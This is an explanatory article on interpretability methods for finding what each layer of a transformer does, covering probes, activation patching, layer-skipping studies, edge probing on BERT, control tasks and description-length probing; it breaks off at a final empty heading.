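# Using a learned model to read out what each layer of a transformer does

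## Layers, readers and what it means for a layer to perform a task

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes text through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to about a hundred in large ones. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text well. Any division of labour among the layers emerges during training rather than being assigned by the designers.

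One way to find out how a transformer's layers divide the work is to train a second model that takes the transformer's internal numbers as input and reports on them. The transformer under study is the *subject model* and the second model is the *reader*. Readers range from tiny classifiers to full language models that answer in prose. How much a reader can establish depends on what it means for a layer to "do" something. The phrase has several meanings, and in practice a layer can fit one without fitting the others.

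### Inside a transformer

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, the embedding. Every layer then updates the vector at every position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update as two additions. With x(0) for the embedding and x(n) for the vector after layer n:

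m = x(n−1) + output of the attention block in layer n

x(n) = m + output of the feed-forward block in layer n

The attention block runs several attention heads in parallel. For the current position, each head calculates a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It multiplies each position's vector by a learned matrix, scales the result by the position's weight and adds the results. The full table of weights is the head's attention pattern. Heads are the only parts of a layer that move information between positions. The feed-forward block handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the vector's original size. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary,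 and those scores become probabilities for the next token.

Both steps only add to the vector, so at any depth it is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own and works as a shared channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and because the stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, different layers can use different parts of it without interfering with each other. Anything a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, but by default a vector stays, so one that layer 3 wrote may still be in the stream at layer 30, whether or not anything still uses it.

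### What goes into a reader and what comes out

A reader can take as input the subject model's activations (vectors recorded while it processes some input), attention patterns, or weights. The simplest reader is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation and outputs a label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes two separate training steps. Developers first train the subject model. A researcher then runs it on labelled examples, stores the activations from one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. Repeating this for each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Some of the best-known early curves are for BERT, a transformer from 2018.

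Other readers give richer outputs. Some turn a middle layer's activation into a prediction of the next token. Others take weights and output a program that should behave like the subject model. The most recent readers are language models that take in activations and output sentences.

### Decodable, computed, used

The claim that a layer handles a property of the text could mean that the property is *decodable* there, so that a reader can recover it from the layer's activations. It could mean that the layer *computes* the property, so that the layer's own output introduces it. Or it could mean that the model *uses* the property from that layer, so that later computation depends on it there.

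In an invented example, a six-layer subject model receives prompts that give the colours of two cups and ask whether they match. Heads in layers 1 and 2 copy both colours to the final position. The feed-forward block of layer 3 compares them and adds a vector for "match" or "no match". Layer 5 uses that vector to raise the score of "yes" or "no". Layers 4 and 6 handle unrelated things such as punctuation.

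A researcher who knows none of this trains a linear probe for "match" on the stream after each layer. She then reverses the match vector in the input to one layer at a time, leaving the other layers' inputs unchanged, and counts how many answers flip.

| Layer (invented model) | Probe accuracy after the layer | Answers that flip when she reverses the property in this layer's input alone |
|---|---|---|
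| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 52% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | 0% |
| 4 | 95% | 0% |
| 5 | 94% | 90% |
| 6 | 96% | 0% |

Which layer does the matching depends on what we mean by doing it. The property is decodable at layers 3 to 6, with layer 6 narrowly in front. Layer 3 computes the property, since accuracy jumps there and only layer 3's output separates the stream before the jump from the stream after it. Layer 5 uses the property. A researcher who reported only the best probe score would name layer 6, which neither computes the property nor uses it.

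Even the jump at layer 3 may not mean that layer 3 computes the answer. A linear probe can only detect a property that is encoded along some direction in the activations. In a real model, an earlier layer might have computed the answer in a form that isn't linear, and layer 3 might only have converted it into one the probe can read.

### Patching and ablation

The third column of the table depends on changing the subject model's internals and watching the output. Activation patching does this by replacing an activation with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards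 "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark that the model later uses. The two prompts share their language and grammar, so the test isolates the landmark. Patching from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether it is necessary. In the invented model, changing the match vector in the whole stream after either layer 3 or layer 4 would flip answers, because layer 5 comes after both. To single out layer 5, the researcher needs path patching, which lets the change reach only one component.

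Ablation removes an activation instead of swapping it. The researcher sets the activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, or skips a whole layer so that the stream passes by unchanged. Ablation is cruder than swapping because a zeroed activation loses everything it carried, including information unrelated to the question, and later layers may receive a vector unlike any that occurred in training. It can also understate a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when the head that normally does the job is disabled, and cite a measurement in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. Deleting the one direction that a probe relied on also might not remove the property, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a fresh probe on the ablated activations before drawing conclusions from the model's behaviour.

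Patching has found gaps in real models about as wide as the one in the invented example. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 80 layers, represents the expertise of the person it is talking to when it has to infer this from how they write. A probe for four levels of expertise did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing, and fell to near chance by layer 40. They then patched in the difference between dialogues that varied only in one speaker's expertise and measured how much of it reached the last layer, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means all. The result was 0.01 for patches at layer 8 and 0.86 for patches at layer 36. Some of this rise is inevitable because the measure has to reach 1 when the patched layer and the measured layer are the same, so the near-zero value at layer 8 is stronger evidence than the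 rise. Consistent with this, patches at layer 8 changed almost none of the five most likely next tokens, while late patches changed about one in three. The study covers only one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, which the same type of model wrote.

A low probe score also does not prove that a layer is unused. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image transformer to count shapes, then probed and patched each layer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at recovering the total count from image patches containing objects, but replacing those patches' activations could change the predicted count. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, although replacing the activations did not change the prediction. The network is small and its images are simple black shapes on a grid, but that also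 made it easy to check every layer.

Activation patching alone does not settle which layer *computes* something. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component can look decisive under activation patching because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components. They instead copy one component's weights from a model trained to follow instructions into its base version, keep the input fixed, and check whether the relevant internal state reappears. This method needs a suitable pair of models, which researchers often lack.

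### When the reader does the task itself

Unlike patching, a trained reader can work out the answer itself. In the cups example, both colours are present at the final position after layer 2, but the subject model has not yet compared them. A linear probe fails there. A small neural network trained on the same activations could learn to do the comparison and score 95%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that layer 2 had already finished the task. A strong enough reader could even succeed on the embeddings, because together they contain the whole prompt and therefore the answer to any question the prompt settles. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between activations and a concept, meaning how much one reveals about the other in principle, which is very little evidence of what the subject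 model has worked out.

Weak readers are less likely to mislead, but they still can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe for parts of speech can score well by picking up word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Readers built from language models also have general knowledge. Given activations from "The Colosseum is in", such a reader could detect the landmark and answer "Rome" from its own training, at a layer where the subject model had not yet retrieved the city. The answer would be correct but would not show what the layer had computed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, and confirm those hypotheses by intervening or by other means. This advice seems to apply even more strongly to readers with more capacity.

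### Whether layers have separate tasks

All of this assumes that a layer has a task for a reader to find. Experiments that skip or rearrange layers give some reason to doubt this. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining, although interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. Lad et al. proposed four broad stages of processing instead of a task per layer, and warned that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap.

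Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, went further with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and a large version of BERT. They skipped blocks of middle layers, reversed them, shuffled them, and ran them in parallel and averaged their outputs. Scores mostly declined gradually. Shuffling the middle layers did less harm than skipping them, so a layer can evidently still contribute when its input comes from a different layer than usual. But when they replaced all the middle layers with copies of the central one, scores fell to chance. The middle layers therefore seem to use a common format but perform different operations on it. Order mattered more for mathematical and reasoning problems than for commonsense ones, which suggests that some tasks are carried out in sequence across layers.

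Later work has complicated this picture without overturning it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B. They found that layers in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed but still mattered for the next token. They read this as many small, largely independent refinements of one prediction, though most of their results rest on ten maths problems. Whether two layers are interchangeable can also depend on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared copying one layer's weights over another's with swapping the two layers' positions. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests disagreed about which layers were safe to remove, and removing those chosen by the worse test did several times as much damage to the model.

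Layers do show some structure. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, skipped or repeated every contiguous block of layers in Qwen3-8B. Skipping or repeating blocks that straddled layer 6 ruined the model's accuracy on exam questions, while repeating a block from layer 18 to layer 22 improved it slightly. These results fit a few broad regions better than 36 separate tasks. A reader trained to always name one task per layer will produce 36 names either way, so its list is weak evidence that each layer has its own task.

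## Training probes on each layer of BERT

Engineers used to build most natural language processing (NLP) software as a pipeline of separate programs, each relying on the ones before it. The first tagged each word as a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. The next worked out the grammar of the sentence, and later ones picked out names, established who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to the things they referred to. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes on the layers of BERT and found that the information for these tasks appeared in roughly the same order. That would divide the layers' work more finely than the few broad regions that layer-skipping experiments support, and several groups have since checked this finding.

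Google trained BERT to fill in words hidden at random in a text and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Its attention heads can use tokens to the right as well as to the left, unlike the heads of a model that predicts the next token. The base version has 12 layers and the large version has 24.

### Edge probing

The method is called edge probing. As with other probes, the researcher trains only the probe, since training BERT further could change its activations to suit the probe. She saves the vector for every token at every layer, counting the embeddings as layer 0.

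Next she marks one or two spans of the sentence, each a word or a phrase. The probe combines the vectors inside each span into a single vector and passes the results to a small neural network, which outputs a label. The probe never receives the vectors outside the spans. If it does better than it could by guessing from the marked words alone, BERT must have already moved information about the rest of the sentence into the vectors inside the spans.

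Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks. The invented sentence "Maria moved her boat into the harbour because it leaked" can illustrate all of them.

| Task | Marked span or spans | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | leaked | verb |
| Constituents | into the harbour | prepositional phrase |
| Dependencies | moved; boat | object |
| Entities | Maria | person |
| Semantic roles | moved; Maria | agent |
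| Coreference | boat; it | same thing |
| Semantic proto-roles | moved; Maria | acts deliberately, is aware, and so on |
| Relation classification | boat; harbour | thing and its destination |

Every task has the same format, so one probe design and one score work for all eight. The score is F1, which combines the fraction of the probe's labels that are correct with the fraction of the correct labels that it finds.

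### Two ways to place a task

Tenney and colleagues gave the probe a blend of layers and measured depth in two ways. They chose this over training one probe per layer and picking the layer with the best score because information about a span may be spread over several layers, and later layers may discard what earlier ones contained.

The first uses *mixing weights*. For the token at position i, the probe receives

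h(i) = γ × [s(0)·h(i, 0) + s(1)·h(i, 1) + … + s(L)·h(i, L)]

where h(i, l) is BERT's vector at layer l, L is the last layer and γ is a learned overall scale. The weights s(0) to s(L) are positive and sum to one. The probe learns them during its own training, separately for each task, so a large weight marks a layer that the probe found useful. Their average position is the *centre of gravity*:

centre of gravity = sum over all layers of l × s(l)

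The second measure is *cumulative scoring*. The researcher trains a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 alone, the second to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. The gain from a layer is the improvement that it brings on test sentences:

gain(l) = Score(l) − Score(l − 1)

The *expected layer* is the average layer number, weighted by gain:

expected layer = [sum of l × gain(l)] ÷ [sum of gain(l)], for layers 1 to L

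This measure leaves out examples the probe already gets right from the embeddings and those it still gets wrong at the final layer. For the remaining examples, it gives roughly the depth at which the probe first gets them right.

The two measures can disagree even about which of two tasks comes first. Suppose a four-layer model gives these results:

| Invented model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
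|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: score | 60 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Names: gain | – | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Names: mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Relations: score | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Relations: gain | – | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Relations: mixing weight | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

For names, the expected layer is (1×20 + 2×5 + 3×5 + 4×0) ÷ 30 = 1.5, and the centre of gravity is 0.10 + 0.30 + 1.50 + 0.80 = 2.7. For relations, the expected layer is (5 + 10 + 15 + 20) ÷ 20 = 2.5, and the centre of gravity is 0.2 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 2.0. So names come before relations by expected layer but after them by centre of gravity.

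Most names are easy to label with just one layer of context, which lowers the expected layer. The full probe still puts half its weight on layer 3 because the vectors there work for both hard and easy names. Performance on relations improves a little at every layer, so the weights stay flat, which puts the centre of gravity in the middle of the network. A value near 12 in the large version of BERT could therefore mean either that the information for a task is concentrated around layer 12 or that it is spread across the layers.

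### The order in BERT

In the real model, both measures gave the same broad order: parts of speech first, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order held in both versions of BERT, and each task tended to be at the same relative depth in both.

The layer numbers differed a lot between the measures. In the 24-layer version, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess many cases from shallow statistics at layers well before those where the difficult cases become readable. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layer that still brought a gain, as in the invented names task.

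Tasks also differed in how many layers they were spread across. Grammatical tasks were concentrated in a few layers. For relation classification and proto-roles, the layer weights were close to uniform and scores rose slowly through nearly the whole network. Entities fit the pipeline only loosely, because the probes labeled many of them correctly at layer 1 and the rest gradually over many later layers.

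Each of these positions describes only part of a task. In one dataset, the probes tagged 89% of words with the right part of speech from the embeddings alone, so the early position of part-of-speech tagging is based on at most the remaining 11%. The positions also reflect only what probes can decode. A gain at layer 5 at most suggests that layer 5 computed something, and neither measure tests whether BERT uses the information, a limit that Tenney and colleagues stated.

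The order in individual sentences could differ from the average. Tenney and colleagues traced the cumulative probes' predictions through the 12-layer model for sentences with ambiguous words. One began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where Toronto is a sports team. The early probes labelled it a place. According to the group's conference poster, by layer 2 or 3 the probes consistently labelled Toronto as the thing being "smoked", and the entity label changed from place to organisation over layers 3 to 7. The semantic role therefore came before the entity type, the reverse of the average order. In another sentence, "china today" is a television network. The label for "today" changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. Its role as the agent emerged in layers 6 to 9, so this sentence followed the average order.

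Tenney and colleagues describe the first case as BERT revising a decision using higher-level information, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Each guess comes from a separately trained probe, so a changed label shows only that different information became readable. Nobody blocked the role information to see whether the entity label still changed. The examples also came from a search for ambiguous sentences, so they don't show how often this happens.

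### Changing the examples and the labels

The order depends partly on which sentences are tested. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results on the 12-layer model, then sorted the examples for seven of the tasks by context length, the distance from the start of the first marked span to the end of the last. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts. A task could therefore appear to be handled in later layers because its dataset contained long contexts.

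The length of the examples can reverse which of two tasks has the lower expected layer. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared dependencies and entities of similar length, dependencies had the lower expected layer in every length range. But if all the dependency examples span nine tokens or more and all the entity examples span three to five, dependencies have the higher expected layer, even though the BERT model is the same.

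They could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by choosing a mix of lengths for each task. Many of those mixes would make odd datasets, and the data still rule out about 96% of the 5,040 possible rankings, so some of what Tenney and colleagues found still holds. But the shifts are large compared with the gaps that people read off the map. Giving two tasks the same distribution of lengths changed the gap between them by 1.24 layers in one case and removed 86% of it in another. A difference of one layer between neighbouring tasks therefore means little unless their length distributions match.

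Choosing labels raises a similar problem, because linguists often have several schemes for the same task. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, compared three schemes for semantic roles on the same sentences. PropBank uses the same few numbered roles for every verb. VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as agent and instrument. FrameNet defines roles for particular situations, such as a buyer and a seller for a purchase. Their English data had 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet labels and 189 FrameNet labels. They used the multilingual version of BERT and a simpler probe with no hidden layer. They learned separate mixing weights for the verb and for the participant whose role the probe predicted.

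English accuracy was similar across the schemes, at 96%, 94% and 92%, but the probes differed in which layers they used for the verb. For the participant, all three probes drew mostly on the layers used for dependency parsing. For the verb, the PropBank probe drew on those layers too, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes drew on layers associated with the identity of the word. This makes sense, because choosing between roles like "buyer" and "traveller" depends on which verb is used, while choosing between numbered roles can rely more on grammar.

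In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the other two. Other researchers had produced the German labels by converting a FrameNet-style dataset, partly automatically. These labels stayed consistent within each type of situation, which probably rewarded the probe for learning groups of verbs. This comparison is also less reliable because the German dataset was less than a quarter the size of the English one and accuracy was only 59–73%. Still, even within one model, the layers where the probes found semantic roles depended on which token the researchers looked at and on what the annotators meant by a role.

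### Other languages and other models

*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) probed the Dutch model BERTje and multilingual BERT on Dutch text, using six datasets for four tasks, and found roughly the familiar order in both models. The mixing weights peaked somewhere between layers 5 and 9 of 12 and then declined, and the peak always came earlier in the multilingual model. For part-of-speech tagging and dependencies, two datasets from different kinds of text gave nearly the same curves, so those results are at least not specific to one dataset.

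The effects varied in size, though. Entity accuracy ranged from 97.9% to 99.1%, and coreference accuracy from 63.0% to 72.9%. Cumulative scoring divides by the total gain, so a task's position would look equally definite whether its accuracy improved by about one percentage point or by ten.

De Vries and colleagues then examined part-of-speech tagging more closely, using a separate probe for each layer of each model, 26 in all. All the probes were right on the same 85% of the test words. The other 1,720 words followed no common pattern, so giving the whole task a single position among the layers averages over differences between words and word classes. Scores for closed classes, such as pronouns and conjunctions, levelled off after about six layers. Scores for verbs kept improving for more layers than scores for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to tell apart in the later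 layers. A word could also be tagged correctly in early layers, wrongly in the middle and correctly again later, as when the probes on multilingual BERT mislabelled one use of the Dutch word "maar" ("but") as an adverb in layers 3 to 7.

Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, examined BERT's own predictions of masked words at each layer instead of training a classifier. They found the same general layering as the probing studies, which suggests that it is not an artifact of the probes, but the layers holding grammatical and semantic information varied by word class.

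The map changes more between models than between languages. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, compared the 12-layer BERT with two models of the same size, XLNet and ELECTRA. They first found that the mixing weights alone don't measure how much each layer contributes, because the contribution also depends on the length of the layer's vectors. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, the probe needs ten times the weight to give them equal influence. XLNet's embeddings are far shorter than the vectors in its later layers. An earlier study found a large weight on the embeddings and concluded that XLNet relied on them for coreference, but the weight may only have compensated for their short length. Lengths vary much less in BERT, so this problem affects the original map less, though perhaps still somewhat.

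Fayyaz and colleagues replaced the weights with a measure of how much each layer helps to compress the labels. Sending N labels with K equally likely values takes N × log₂(K) bits. If a probe can predict the labels from the layer's activations, the sender needs to transmit only the cost of learning the probe and of correcting its errors:

compression = N × log₂(K) ÷ (total bits needed with the probe)

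With four possible labels, sending the labels for 1,000 examples takes 2,000 bits without a probe. If the probe reduces the total to 500 bits, compression is 4. A useless probe gives a compression of 1. Unlike accuracy, compression is lower for a layer if the probe needs a lot of training data to extract the labels from it.

BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA had fairly similar compression at their best layers, with respective scores of 15.25, 14.13 and 16.15 for dependencies and 4.58, 3.97 and 5.88 for coreference. But linguistic information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training goals explain this. BERT and XLNet have to recover particular words at the end, so their last layers may lose general information about the sentence. ELECTRA is trained to detect words that another network has replaced, which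 requires context up to the last layer. They did not test this explanation by changing only the training goal. Whatever the cause, a result for one layer of BERT can't be assumed to hold for the same layer of another 12-layer model.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) most directly challenged the idea that BERT's layers form a pipeline. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, they re-examined the probes of Tenney and colleagues, along with another 2019 study that had placed surface features, grammar and meaning in successive parts of BERT, and concluded that the pipeline-like separation lacked conclusive support. Their own probe, GridLoc, also takes account of token position, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed. The seed matters because a learned weight can depend on the probe's random starting point, so a gap of a fraction of a layer between two tasks could disappear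 when the probes are retrained. Using GridLoc, they found stronger regularities than those associated with depth. They still think that BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but doubt that layers are the best way to describe it.

The replications support the claim that, in BERT and its close relatives, information about single words and local grammar tends to become readable in earlier layers than information that links distant parts of a sentence. They do not support assigning a separate task to each layer.

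### A rule that probes miss in the first layer

Researchers still probe models layer by layer, as Okamoto and Sarti did with Llama-3.3-70B. In a model of that size, nobody knows what each layer does independently of the probe, so it's hard to tell when a probe has missed something. This is easier to check in very small models.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers with one or two layers to continue sequences of numbers. Each sequence followed one of two rules. In the first, the next number is the sum of the previous two, and in the second, it is twice the latest number plus three times the one before. Both rules keep only the remainder after division by 127. Starting from 1 and 2, the first rule gives 3, 5, 8, 13 and the second gives 7, 20, 61, 55. The input doesn't include the rule, so the model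 has to infer it from the numbers.

Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes to identify which rule a sequence followed, using 1,000 sequences per rule for training and another 1,000 for testing. They probed each layer twice, once at the combined output of the attention heads and once in the feed-forward block, just after its nonlinear function. The scores below give the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen sequence from one rule above a randomly chosen sequence from the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

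| Model | First layer, both places | Second layer, attention | Second layer, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer (two models) | 0.480–0.492 | – | – |
| Two layers, width 256, 2 heads | 0.478–0.491 | 0.502 | 0.998 |
| Two layers, width 256, 4 heads | 0.489 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| Two layers, width 512, 2 heads | 0.489–0.491 | 0.942 | 0.997 |
| Two layers, width 512, 4 heads | 0.491–0.492 | 0.991 | 0.996 |

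Probes on the first layer did no better than guessing in any model, while probes on the second layer's feed-forward block were almost perfect in every model that had a second layer. Each figure is an average over 14 sequence positions from a single split of the data, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. In one model, probes could not read the rule from the second layer's attention output but read it easily from the feed-forward block that followed. This is consistent with the feed-forward block converting the rule from a nonlinear form into one that a linear probe can read.

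The one-layer models took much longer to train, but they also learned the task, so a transformer does not need a second layer to work out the rule. Chen and colleagues gave one of these models six random numbers followed by two that obeyed one of the rules, and asked for the next. It was right 99.5% of the time for the first rule and 100% for the second. The two rules usually require different answers, so the model's output must depend on which rule applies, even though the probes did not detect the rule in its only layer.

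We don't yet know how the one-layer models do this. They may compute the answer from the recent numbers without representing the rule as a separate quantity, in which case the model does not need the quantity the probe was trained to predict. Or they may represent the rule in a form that no linear probe can read. A probe with a hidden layer, like the one in edge probing, might find it, but such a probe could also be computing the rule from the recent numbers itself. Control tasks are meant to detect this.

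## Two tests of the BERT layer map: control tasks and removal

The BERT map shows where a probe can recover each property. However, the probe itself may have learned to compute the property, and BERT may never use it. Researchers use control tasks to check whether the probe did this. To find out whether BERT uses a property, they remove it from the activations and see whether BERT's predictions get worse.

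### Random labels for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. A control task keeps the activations of the real task but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "boat" might be labelled an adverb in every training and test sentence. No subject model can have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its activation and memorising its tag. It has to guess the tags of words that never occurred in its training data.

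In the dependency task, the probe has to point from each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: point to itself, to the start of the sentence or to the end.

Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers of recurrent network above its word embeddings. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and has no attention heads. The results for part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's layer 1 were:

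| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe can memorise a random tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Most of its capacity was also unnecessary, since cutting its hidden units from 1,000 to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task, compared with 12.2 points on the control task. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help.

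The extra capacity may even have caused errors. The large probe often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of "name" and "plural", which a linear probe is less able to do.

Low selectivity is not always a reason to reject a probe. When predicting dependencies, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the probe was still about three points more accurate than the simplest alternative, and simple probes may be unable to extract some of what ELMo encodes about grammar.

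### Which ELMo layer is better at parts of speech

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang found the same small difference in accuracy, but probes on layer 2 had higher selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy, layer 1 | Accuracy, layer 2 | Selectivity, layer 1 | Selectivity, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 96.6% | 26.0 | 31.4 |
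| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 97.0% | 4.5 | 8.8 |

The linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 71.2% at layer 1 to 65.2% at layer 2. The probe is therefore more selective on layer 2 because words are harder to identify there, not because their real tags are easier to read. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe on layer 1 gets some of its accuracy by identifying the word and mapping it to its usual tag, while a probe on layer 2 has to rely more on the part-of-speech information ELMo has computed. They offer this as an alternative explanation and did not test it separately. They also describe layer 2 as more selective for every probe, but their simplest dependency probe has a selectivity of 6.7 at layer 1 and 6.2 at layer 2.

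The most accurate layer can differ from the most selective one in a transformer too. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer relative of BERT on text generated from a grammar of English, then probed it on real sentences for the shape of the grammatical tree. A linear probe was most accurate at layers 5 to 7, with 80.3%, but most selective at layer 9. Accuracy on random labels fell from 75.8% at the embeddings to 59.5% at layer 9, so here as well, words became harder to recognise with depth. But layer 9 was only 0.2 points less accurate than the best layers and only about one point more selective than layer 6. With a two-layer probe, layer 6 was both the most accurate and the most selective.

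### Description-length probing

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They count the bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. Fayyaz and colleagues later based their compression scores on this measure.

Voita and Titov calculate this cost in two ways. With the *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to shorten the next block:

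code length = t × log₂(K) − sum over later blocks of log₂ p(block)

Here t is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p(block) is the probability the current probe gives the correct labels of the next block.

Suppose that probes on layers A and B predict 1,000 labels, each with four possible values. The first 100 labels take 2 bits each to encode on either layer, or 200 bits. On layer A, the probe learns quickly, so the next 300 labels take 0.5 bits each and the last 600 take 0.2 bits each, for a total of 470 bits. On layer B, the probe learns slowly, so the middle 300 labels take 1.2 bits each. The last 600 again take 0.2 bits each, and the total is 680 bits, although both probes reach the same final accuracy.

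With the *variational code*, the sender transmits the trained probe and then the corrections to its predictions:

code length = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of [sum of log₂ p(label | activation)]

The two sides agree in advance on a distribution α over the probe's possible weights, and training turns it into a narrower distribution β. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe that change. A probe that needs many precisely set weights takes more bits to send than one that captures a simple pattern.

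Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using a large probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is the embeddings, and code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, real / random tags | Online code, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
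| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length therefore reveals memorisation without the need to search for a suitably weak probe.

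For the real tags, the code is shortest at layer 1, so layer 1 is better by both description length and accuracy. For the random tags, the code is longest at layer 2, which fits Hewitt and Liang's finding that words are harder to recognise there. Selectivity combines the results for both sets of tags into one number, which is higher at layer 2 only because of the random tags.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, accuracy was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 in one run (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower in another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the two layers' code lengths stayed well apart. Code length did not separate the layers this clearly on every task. The variational code was shorter for layer 1 on all seven edge-probing tasks, but the online code was slightly shorter for layer 2 on entities and relation classification.

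### What a perfect probe would find

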